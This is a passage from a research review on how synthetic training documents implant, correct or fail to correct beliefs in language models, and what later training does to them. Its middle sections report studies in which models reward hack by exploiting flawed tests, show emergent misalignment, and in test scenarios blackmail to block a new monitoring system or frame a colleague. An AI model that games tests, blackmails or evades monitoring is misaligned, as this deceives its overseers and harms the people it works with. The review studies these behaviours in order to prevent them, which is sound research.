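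Real misinformation is harder to correct because a false number often comes with a false story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 after the corrected posts, and 1 after the neutral text. Misleading wording about arrests led the model to assert them even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. Similarly, a developer who changed a cake recipe's temperature from 450°F to 350°F but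 kept a passage about the fierce heat that cakes need might still teach the model the error.

### Why training ignores the warnings

Part of the explanation may be that documents with warnings do not show the model what to say when there is no warning. Suppose a model's log-odds of writing "450°F" instead of "350°F" are *a* in ordinary text and *a* + *b* in a document that carries a warning. It starts with *a* = −4 and *b* = 0, which gives 450°F a probability of about 2% in both. Every training document has a warning and says 450°F, so training raises the sum *a* + *b*. The two numbers affect the sum equally, and gradient descent therefore raises them by the same amount:

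before training: a = −4, b = 0

after training: a = 0, b = 4

The probability of 450°F is now 98% in documents with warnings, as the training data requires, but it has also risen to 50% in ordinary text. The values *a* = −4 and *b* = 8 would fit the documents equally well without changing the model's ordinary answers, but nothing in the data favours them.

Mayne and colleagues showed that real models can learn a solution of this second kind. They trained a Qwen model on documents about an invented 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius, with repeated warnings, and at the same time on the original model's answers to 150 questions about it. None of those answers accepted the claim. The trained model predicted unseen documents as well as one trained without the answers, with the same loss of 1.12, and kept denying the eruption in conversation. When the experimenters removed the 150 questions and continued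 training on the documents, the belief rate rose quickly.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true, meaning that training tends to settle on that solution even when another fits the data equally well. The simple model above doesn't account for the second half of the experiment. Once *a* = −4 and *b* = 8 fit the documents, hardly any error is left to push *a* upwards. Something else must make the denying solution unstable, and they leave open where it comes from.

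One of several rival explanations raised in discussion of the paper is that the model is reasoning sensibly, since a long and emphatic denial suggests that somebody believes the claim. This might justify a small increase in belief, but it doesn't explain why models learn so much more from "Sheeran did not win" than from a warning around "Sheeran won".

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) suggests that the warnings may contain too few tokens compared with the documents. The version with reminders around every sentence is evidence against a simple form of this idea.

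Others blame the narrow training. They argue that if models generally ignored such labels, they would believe that Harry Potter is real, so the effect may depend on a high learning rate or on seeing one claim thousands of times in a short run. Mayne and colleagues agree that lower learning rates and more varied data are worth testing, but note that much of what people write about Harry Potter describes him as a character in books and films. None of the warnings in their documents gave that kind of description. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapters, up to 64, and found no difference, but did not try training all of a model's weights.

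They guess that models have rarely seen documents annotated this way and so have not learned what the annotations imply for their beliefs. A small attempt to teach models this, using examples about other claims, had mixed or negative results. Another researcher reported that warnings worked better when they came from a credible expert or named a known fiction writer, but later attributed most of the difference to phrasing.

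*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points to a possible mechanism. In models that had only been pretrained, truth probes could detect whether a negated statement was true, yet several of the models did not use this information in their answers. Later stages of training corrected the answers. Training on plain documents might likewise bypass a model's grasp of negation, but Laubrock did not study how models learn new claims, so the connection is speculative.

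### Changing the training instead of the text

Penman's remedy leaves the documents unmarked and alters what the model learns from them. A small network, which he calls Goggles, reads the activations and gradients during training and adds a correction to the gradient:

new weights = optimiser step (old weights, g + r)

Here g is the ordinary gradient from predicting the document and r is the correction. To train Goggles, Penman gave a copy of the model a prompt saying that certain documents were fictional and recorded its answers to questions about them. He then adjusted the network until models trained through it gave similar answers without the prompt. Training took about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. He could then apply the network to documents on new subjects.

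He compared how often the trained models treated the invented content as false:

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without warnings, through Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Documents plus distillation from a warned teacher | 95% | 100% | Not run | Not run |

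The last row adds context distillation from a teacher that knows the documents are fictional. It worked at least as well as Goggles in Penman's tests, but it requires new questions and teacher answers for every subject. It also closely resembles Mayne and colleagues' use of 150 questions, and their experiment shows what can happen when training continues on the documents without such questions. Penman reports that the effect of Goggles lasts under continued training on the false documents, but the network was still editing the gradients throughout.

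All of these tests used LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, and the method failed when the learning rate was lower than the one used to train Goggles. The method is meant for text that a developer cannot rewrite, such as a large corpus known to contain falsehoods. Writing better documents is a much easier way to correct a single wrong baking temperature.

### Whose words the model is learning

The effect of a sentence also depends on who appears to be saying it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. For each belief, they generated 343 short reactions that someone holding it might express to everyday events, such as a late bus. Fewer than 2% of the reactions contained a word naming the belief. They trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70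 billion parameters, on these reactions.

Clinicians wrote the questionnaire used to measure the result. Each item offers six replies, one for each belief. Some items concern immediate reactions, as the training data did. Others concern other levels of thinking, such as general rules for living, what a person notices, or how they explain an event. At five levels absent from training, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when they chose it 16.7% of the time on average.

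Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences in four ways. In Llama 3.1 8B the shifts were as follows:

| Presentation of the sentences | Shift at untrained levels |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies in a conversation | 22.0 points |
| The thoughts of another person, Sam | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

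Two other models showed the same order. Grammatical person can't be the reason, because the first-person thought record had less effect than the report of Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies, but they warn that the four presentations also differ in format. Even the worksheet kept about half of the effect, so presenting a belief as an example for study did not prevent the model from adopting it.

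It is uncertain how far this applies to facts. A model's belief about itself is closer to a character trait than to a fact such as a baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats and documents implanted factual claims about equally well.

A correction that describes the model's own beliefs could also teach it the error. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* reports an experiment that trained the model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model adopted harmless claims to a moderate extent and harmful ones much less. A correction that begins "Many language models wrongly believe that cakes bake at 450°F" could therefore teach a model that it is supposed to believe this.

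### Critiques that quote the error

A model-written critique often repeats the mistake before explaining it. A developer who trains a model on the whole exchange also trains it to predict the wrong answer, and the critique comes afterward, like a warning at the end of a document. The model would probably learn the error from such data, but this is an inference from the experiments with documents.

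One precaution is to exclude the wrong answer from the training loss, so that the model reads it but never learns to produce it. In a similar short experiment, which they left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing a false claim in the user's message, excluded it from the loss, and trained the model to reply with a complete document asserting the claim. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. Contextual shadowing, described by Park and colleagues, would explain this, since training puts little pressure on a model to store a claim in its weights when it can copy the claim from the prompt.

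Sutradhar and Roger also excluded the false claim in the prompt from the loss when they trained a model to believe whatever is in a tag. Training on the documents alone made the model drift from its usual behaviour and start mentioning the tag, so they mixed in ordinary examples. A developer who excludes quoted errors from the loss may need to mix in ordinary examples too. The model still learns to produce the critique, so the critique should state the right answer and mention the wrong one as little as possible.

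*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training on pairs of false claims and corrections. It argues that explicitly labeling a claim as false stops a model from absorbing it, which the results above make doubtful for documents. But the proposed training also rewards the model for producing the correction instead of the false claim, and this probably matters more than the label.

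### Rewriting a correction

Suppose a developer has drafted this document to correct the model's belief about cakes:

> The following passage is false and nobody should believe it. Bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes. The fierce heat makes the batter rise quickly and gives the cake its structure. The passage above is false.

Two of the four sentences teach the error and its supporting story, and no sentence gives the right temperature. A better version would be:

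> Cakes bake at 350°F, not 450°F, because the higher heat browns the outside before the middle sets. Heat the oven to 350°F and check the middle with a skewer before taking the cake out.

Most of the other documents could leave out 450°F and use 350°F in recipes, oven manuals and code. For a conversation, the developer could have a user ask whether a recipe's 450°F is right, begin the assistant's reply with "Bake it at 350°F", and train only on that reply.

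The evidence for these choices varies:

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Remove passages that assert the error, even with warnings | Tested on six invented claims and several models |
| Put "not" in the same sentence as the error | Tested on two invented claims |
| State the right answer | Tested as an addition to warnings, where it helped only partly |
| Correct the story as well as the number | Tested on one set of real posts |
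| Leave the error out of most documents | Inferred from the "dentist" result |
| Exclude a quoted error from the training loss | Tested in one informal experiment |
| Give the right answer as the model's own reply | Inferred from beliefs about the self |
| Avoid saying that the model holds the error | Inferred from the experiment with Qwen3 |

The models in the experiments with invented claims did not believe the falsehoods beforehand. The experiments therefore show which wordings keep a model from learning an error, but a wording that passes may still be too weak to remove an error the model already holds. The developer should also test the result with fill-in-the-blank questions, since the model that denied Holloway was a dentist in its open-ended answers still completed the sentence with "dentist".

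## Whether a revision lasts and what else it changes

A developer who has trained a model to give 350°F will probably train it again later, perhaps to write better code. The correction may weaken during that training, and may also affect what the model learns from it. The documents may also have changed beliefs unrelated to baking. A belief rate measured straight after training on the documents would not show any of these effects.

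### An implanted belief that passed its tests

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a belief implanted with documents would control what a model learned afterwards. The belief concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that exits before any test can fail. Earlier research had found that models trained to reward hack can begin to misbehave in unrelated settings, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers can largely prevent this by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, although the model still learns to reward hack.

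Jose and Stastny wanted to replace the prompt with training documents. They had Claude models write about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) set in a world where developers welcome reward hacking because it helps them find and fix flawed tests. One is a fictional magazine article dated 2035 about how the industry came to accept this view. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of web pages. Their procedure was similar to that of Slocum and colleagues but used about ten times as much synthetic text.

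The model then passed the belief tests. It favoured reward hacking more than the original model when it was asked directly, given related tasks, warned that it had learned something false, or put in a debate. It was also more approving of actual reward-hacking programs, whether the experimenters said that it or another model had written them.

Jose and Stastny then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat, and the models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. To measure misalignment, Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model in difficult situations and rated its conduct, such as whether it deceived a user. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to block a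 new monitoring system or could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

After learning to cheat, the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs, and the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four, so the documents had made the outcome worse. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores together. This gives p = 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs.

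Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised the score in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds 0.09 to an average of ten scores. Without that scenario, the averages were as follows:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

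Misalignment therefore rose about four times as much in the document-trained model. When Jose and Stastny repaired the problems so that cheating no longer worked, that model's misalignment reached only 0.334 after the same training, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat. An inoculation prompt still reduced misalignment in that model, although one of the two prompts they tried worked unreliably.

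### Adding a link and overriding one

In a second experiment, the documents did influence the effect of later training. About 19,000 documents claimed that AI systems that exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat barely changed how often the original Llama gave consequentialist reasons when answering ethical questions. When Llama was trained on the documents and then learned to cheat, it gave such reasons much more often than after either kind of training alone.

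Jose and Stastny conclude that documents add a new association more easily than they override an old one. Llama presumably learned in pretraining that reward hacking goes with being a bad AI, and 200 million tokens is very little compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining. They suspect their documents even strengthened the old association. A text arguing that reward hacking isn't a sign of misalignment still mentions the two together, which may have had an effect like that of the warnings in Mayne and colleagues' experiments.

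The two experiments don't isolate this explanation, because they also differ in their subject, the number of documents and the outcome measured. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the first set of documents also added a new association, between reward hacking and being helpful. The failure may have another cause. The published sample document praises systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers, whereas reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit loopholes without reporting them. A model that fully believed the document could therefore still consider its own cheating wrong. The model's approval of actual cheating programs is evidence against this, but documents about those particular cheats might have worked better, as Jose and Stastny suggest.

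The paper tested one model on one set of problems with LoRA adapters, and it warns that larger-scale training or changes to all of the weights might succeed. Its subject is also closer to a value than to a fact such as a baking temperature. Even so, a model can apparently pass a demanding set of belief tests while an older association continues to shape what it learns. A model that gives 350°F in every test might likewise return to 450°F more readily than expected if later training touches on the old belief.

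### Other studies of documents and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that used more text but had weaker effects. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems choose to behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

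On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies ranked as expected, with the copy trained on documents about good behaviour first. On most of the chat tests, that copy and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests in which the model carries out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did best.

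OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made questions of good conduct more prominent to the model, so it might have learned good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than their claims about it. Researchers who compared only the first and third copies would have attributed the effect to the claims.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This cut the model's blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers also put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning that rewarded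 harmless behaviour, and the versions trained on documents kept their advantage over the others to the end.

Training on conversations added to these gains. In one set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives carefully reasoned advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the test scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of examples written to resemble those scenarios, and led to better results on a broader assessment. However, the models trained on the constitution did not fully apply the facts they had learned about Claude to themselves, and still gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they think.

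Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that documents can influence what a model learns later. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. In one case described by Jose and Stastny, the documents linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values, and training a model to have one then brought out the other. Few models would already connect the two, so this result fits Jose and Stastny's view that documents are good at adding associations.

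The later training differs across these studies in a way that may explain much of the disagreement:

| Documents | Later training | Effect of the documents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking is acceptable (Jose and Stastny) | Rewards cheating | More misalignment, contrary to what the documents were meant to do |
| Reward hackers are consequentialists (Jose and Stastny) | Rewards cheating | More consequentialist reasoning, as the documents describe |
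| AI systems behave well or badly (OpenAI) | Rewards correct answers, with no safety training | Little difference between the two, except on questions like the documents |
| A specification and its values (Li and colleagues) | Examples of good conduct | The documents influence which values the model adopts |
| Claude's constitution and stories (Kutasov and colleagues) | Rewards harmless behaviour | The improvement lasts |

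Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction as its documents, while OpenAI's was mostly unrelated to the documents. In Jose and Stastny's first experiment, the later training rewarded the behaviour that tends to cause misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it, so their results don't contradict Jose and Stastny's.

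The amount of text does not explain the difference in results well. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents for each copy, while 14 million tokens of stories were enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly in one of Anthropic's experiments. But the studies also used different models, documents and tests, and Anthropic did not put its models through the later training that OpenAI used. Jose and Stastny cite a less favourable result from Khursheed and colleagues, who trained models to comply with any request and found that adding synthetic documents to conversations about good conduct brought no improvement.

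### Undoing a revision

A developer who has implanted a belief with LoRA can sometimes undo the change exactly by deleting the adapter. If the developer has merged the adapter into the weights and trained the merged model further, they need an earlier copy of the model to do this. Deleting an adapter also can't remove an error learned in pretraining, because no separate part of the weights holds that error.

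Training a model against an implanted belief may not restore its original answer. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the answer to a question was 350°F, and experimenters then implanted 450°F. Documents saying that 450°F is wrong might bring back 350°F, but they might also leave the model with 400°F or willing to accept either temperature. Davidson and colleagues observed something like the last outcome when they tried to replace one invented answer with another and the model continued to accept both. The belief rate for 450°F could fall in any of these cases.

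Le-Cascarino, in *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, studied the two directions in sequence, first implanting claims with SDF and then trying to reverse them with text that used different styles of framing. The evaluation had 34 eligible questions, which limits what it can show. If a model answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 34) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points either way. A test of this size could detect a complete reversal, but it could not reliably rank the styles of framing, especially if each style covered only some of the questions.

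Larger experiments on related questions suggest that training can weaken a belief without contradicting it. In OpenAI's study, much of the effect of the documents about bad behaviour disappeared during training on mathematics and code. Davidson and colleagues' models also lost the ability to produce invented facts when training moved to unrelated facts. A test of a reversal therefore needs a second copy of the model, trained on an equal amount of unrelated text. If the belief rate falls from 90% to 30% after training on corrections, but to 40% after training on unrelated text, the content of the corrections accounts for only about 10 points of the 60-point fall.

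A suppressed belief can also come back. Belief in the invented eruption of Vesuvius returned when Mayne and colleagues dropped the questions about it but kept training on the false documents. A correction to a natural error could fail similarly if developers continue pretraining on web text that repeats the error. Including some of the correction data in each later round of training might prevent this, though these experiments don't show how much is needed.

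Pretraining also helps to reverse an implanted belief, but it may not help to correct a natural error. If Jose and Stastny are right about overriding, success at reversing implanted beliefs could make developers too confident that they can correct natural errors.

### How far a change spreads

A good correction to the model's belief about the baking temperature should also change its advice on baking times, but not its beliefs about how hot a pizza oven gets or when the French Revolution began.

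*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared two ways of changing a model's views. In one, the researchers trained models on conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on broader questions about their outlook, but the training also affected results on a separate test for gender bias. In the other, they used SDF to teach models about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but not when given loosely related questions or practical tasks.

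The second result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models used implanted claims in most practical tasks. The tasks may explain the difference. To write a program that controls an oven, a model has to choose a temperature, so it has to use its belief about baking. But it can complete many tasks that involve farming or medicine without using the attitude it learned toward factory farms or overdiagnosis.

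An informal experiment with two small Llama 3 models looked for the same kind of spread inside the model. A researcher implanted three false claims by SDF, one at a time, and used a truth probe to rate 20 statements that each claim made more likely, 20 negations of them and 20 unrelated statements. The probe took the average activations for known true and false statements, μ(true) and μ(false), and rated a new activation a by

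probability of true = σ(w · a), where w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. After training on false baking instructions, such as adding frozen butter to cake batter, the ratings changed as follows:

| Model | Implanted claim | Statements the claim makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.09 to 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.45 |

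The larger model came to rate one of the three claims much higher but hardly changed its ratings of that claim's consequences. It raised its ratings of related statements for only one of the other two claims. The smaller model raised its ratings of related statements for all three claims, but it also rated some unrelated statements higher, so some of the increase may have been indiscriminate.

Among the consequences and their negations, statements with ratings near 0 or 1 moved most, towards the middle. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that confident beliefs are the hardest to change, because a statement rated 0.98 has almost no room to rise, and a probe's rating doesn't measure how much training text supports a claim. The unrelated statements showed no such pattern, so a general drift towards the middle doesn't fully explain it.

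### Losing the difference between true and false

The same experiment found that implanting falsehoods can blur a model's representation of truth in general. The researcher measured the gap between the probe's average ratings for obviously true statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, and obviously false ones. There were 40 statements in all. In the larger model, the gap depended on the training text:

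| Training text | Gap between true and false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions, 40,000 documents | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet, 60,000 documents | 0.73 |
| Mathematics whose results depend on location, 80,000 documents | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues, 80,000 examples | 0.88 |
| Truthful conversations with an assistant, 80,000 examples | 0.89 |
| Mathematical reasoning, 80,000 examples | 0.75 |

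Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the effect, so an outdated probe could not fully explain it. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones less clearly than before training.

It is less certain that falsehood was the cause. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap about as much as two of the false claims did. The gap also shrank as the number of false documents grew, so the amount of training could explain why one claim reduced it more than another. A developer would learn most from a comparison with synthetic documents about a true claim. If those also narrowed the gap, a correction to 350°F could have the same side effect as an implanted error.

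Sutradhar and Roger looked for a related kind of damage with the real-or-fictional test described earlier, which they took from 2026 work by Nutter and colleagues. They paired 24 invented names with real ones of the same type, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy, and defined

reality separation = average probability of "real" for real things − average probability of "real" for invented things

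A score of 1 is perfect. The researchers tested the original Qwen3-8B, 25 copies that had each learned one false claim by SDF, and the single model they had trained to believe claims placed in a tag.

| Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for invented things | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| One false claim by SDF (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
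| Many false claims, each with its tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF models became much more likely to treat nonexistent things as real, even though each had trained on documents about only one claim. They did not become more likely to reject real things. Famous fictional names such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader were mostly unaffected, with separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925.

One possible reason is that synthetic documents present many invented people, studies and organisations as real. A model might learn that an unfamiliar name usually refers to something that exists. Documents written to correct an error could have the same effect if they contain invented bakers and baking studies. The experiment doesn't show whether leaving out invented details would prevent the damage.

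The model trained with tags kept more of the distinction despite training on about a thousand false claims. It learned to connect each claim with a tag, and its training also included ordinary instructions answered by the original model. Either could have helped preserve the distinction, so the comparison doesn't show that training on many false claims is safer than training on one.

### Damage to ordinary skills

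Training on documents can also make a model worse at conversation. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* describes models that answered normally but then kept generating random tokens or text resembling a web page. This affected 2 to 10% of responses in some experiments with gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and almost none with Kimi K2.5. Adding a stop marker to the end of each document was not enough to fix this. Some of the trained models also scored lower on tests of general knowledge and following instructions.

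Sutradhar and Roger, by contrast, found no loss on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the same models had become much worse at recognising when something was invented, so normal scores on such tests don't rule out other damage.

### A checklist of controls

A developer correcting a model's baking temperature could use these controls to separate the effect of the correction from other effects of training:

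- Train a second copy on the same amount of text about baking that never gives a temperature. This shows how much of the change comes from the subject and the extra training.
- Train a third copy on documents that support a different temperature. If it changes in the same way as the corrected model on some test, that test isn't measuring belief in 350°F.
- Give all the copies, and the original model, the same later training, then repeat the belief tests. Do this several times, because single runs can differ as widely as Jose and Stastny's did.
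- Write two lists of related claims before training, one of claims that should change and one of claims that should not, and test both.
- Count answers of 350°F, 450°F and any other temperature separately, and check whether the model still accepts 450°F when someone else proposes it.
- Test the model on plainly true and false statements about other subjects, and on real and invented names that do not appear in the documents.
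- Check general skills, including whether the model ends its answers properly, at several points during training.
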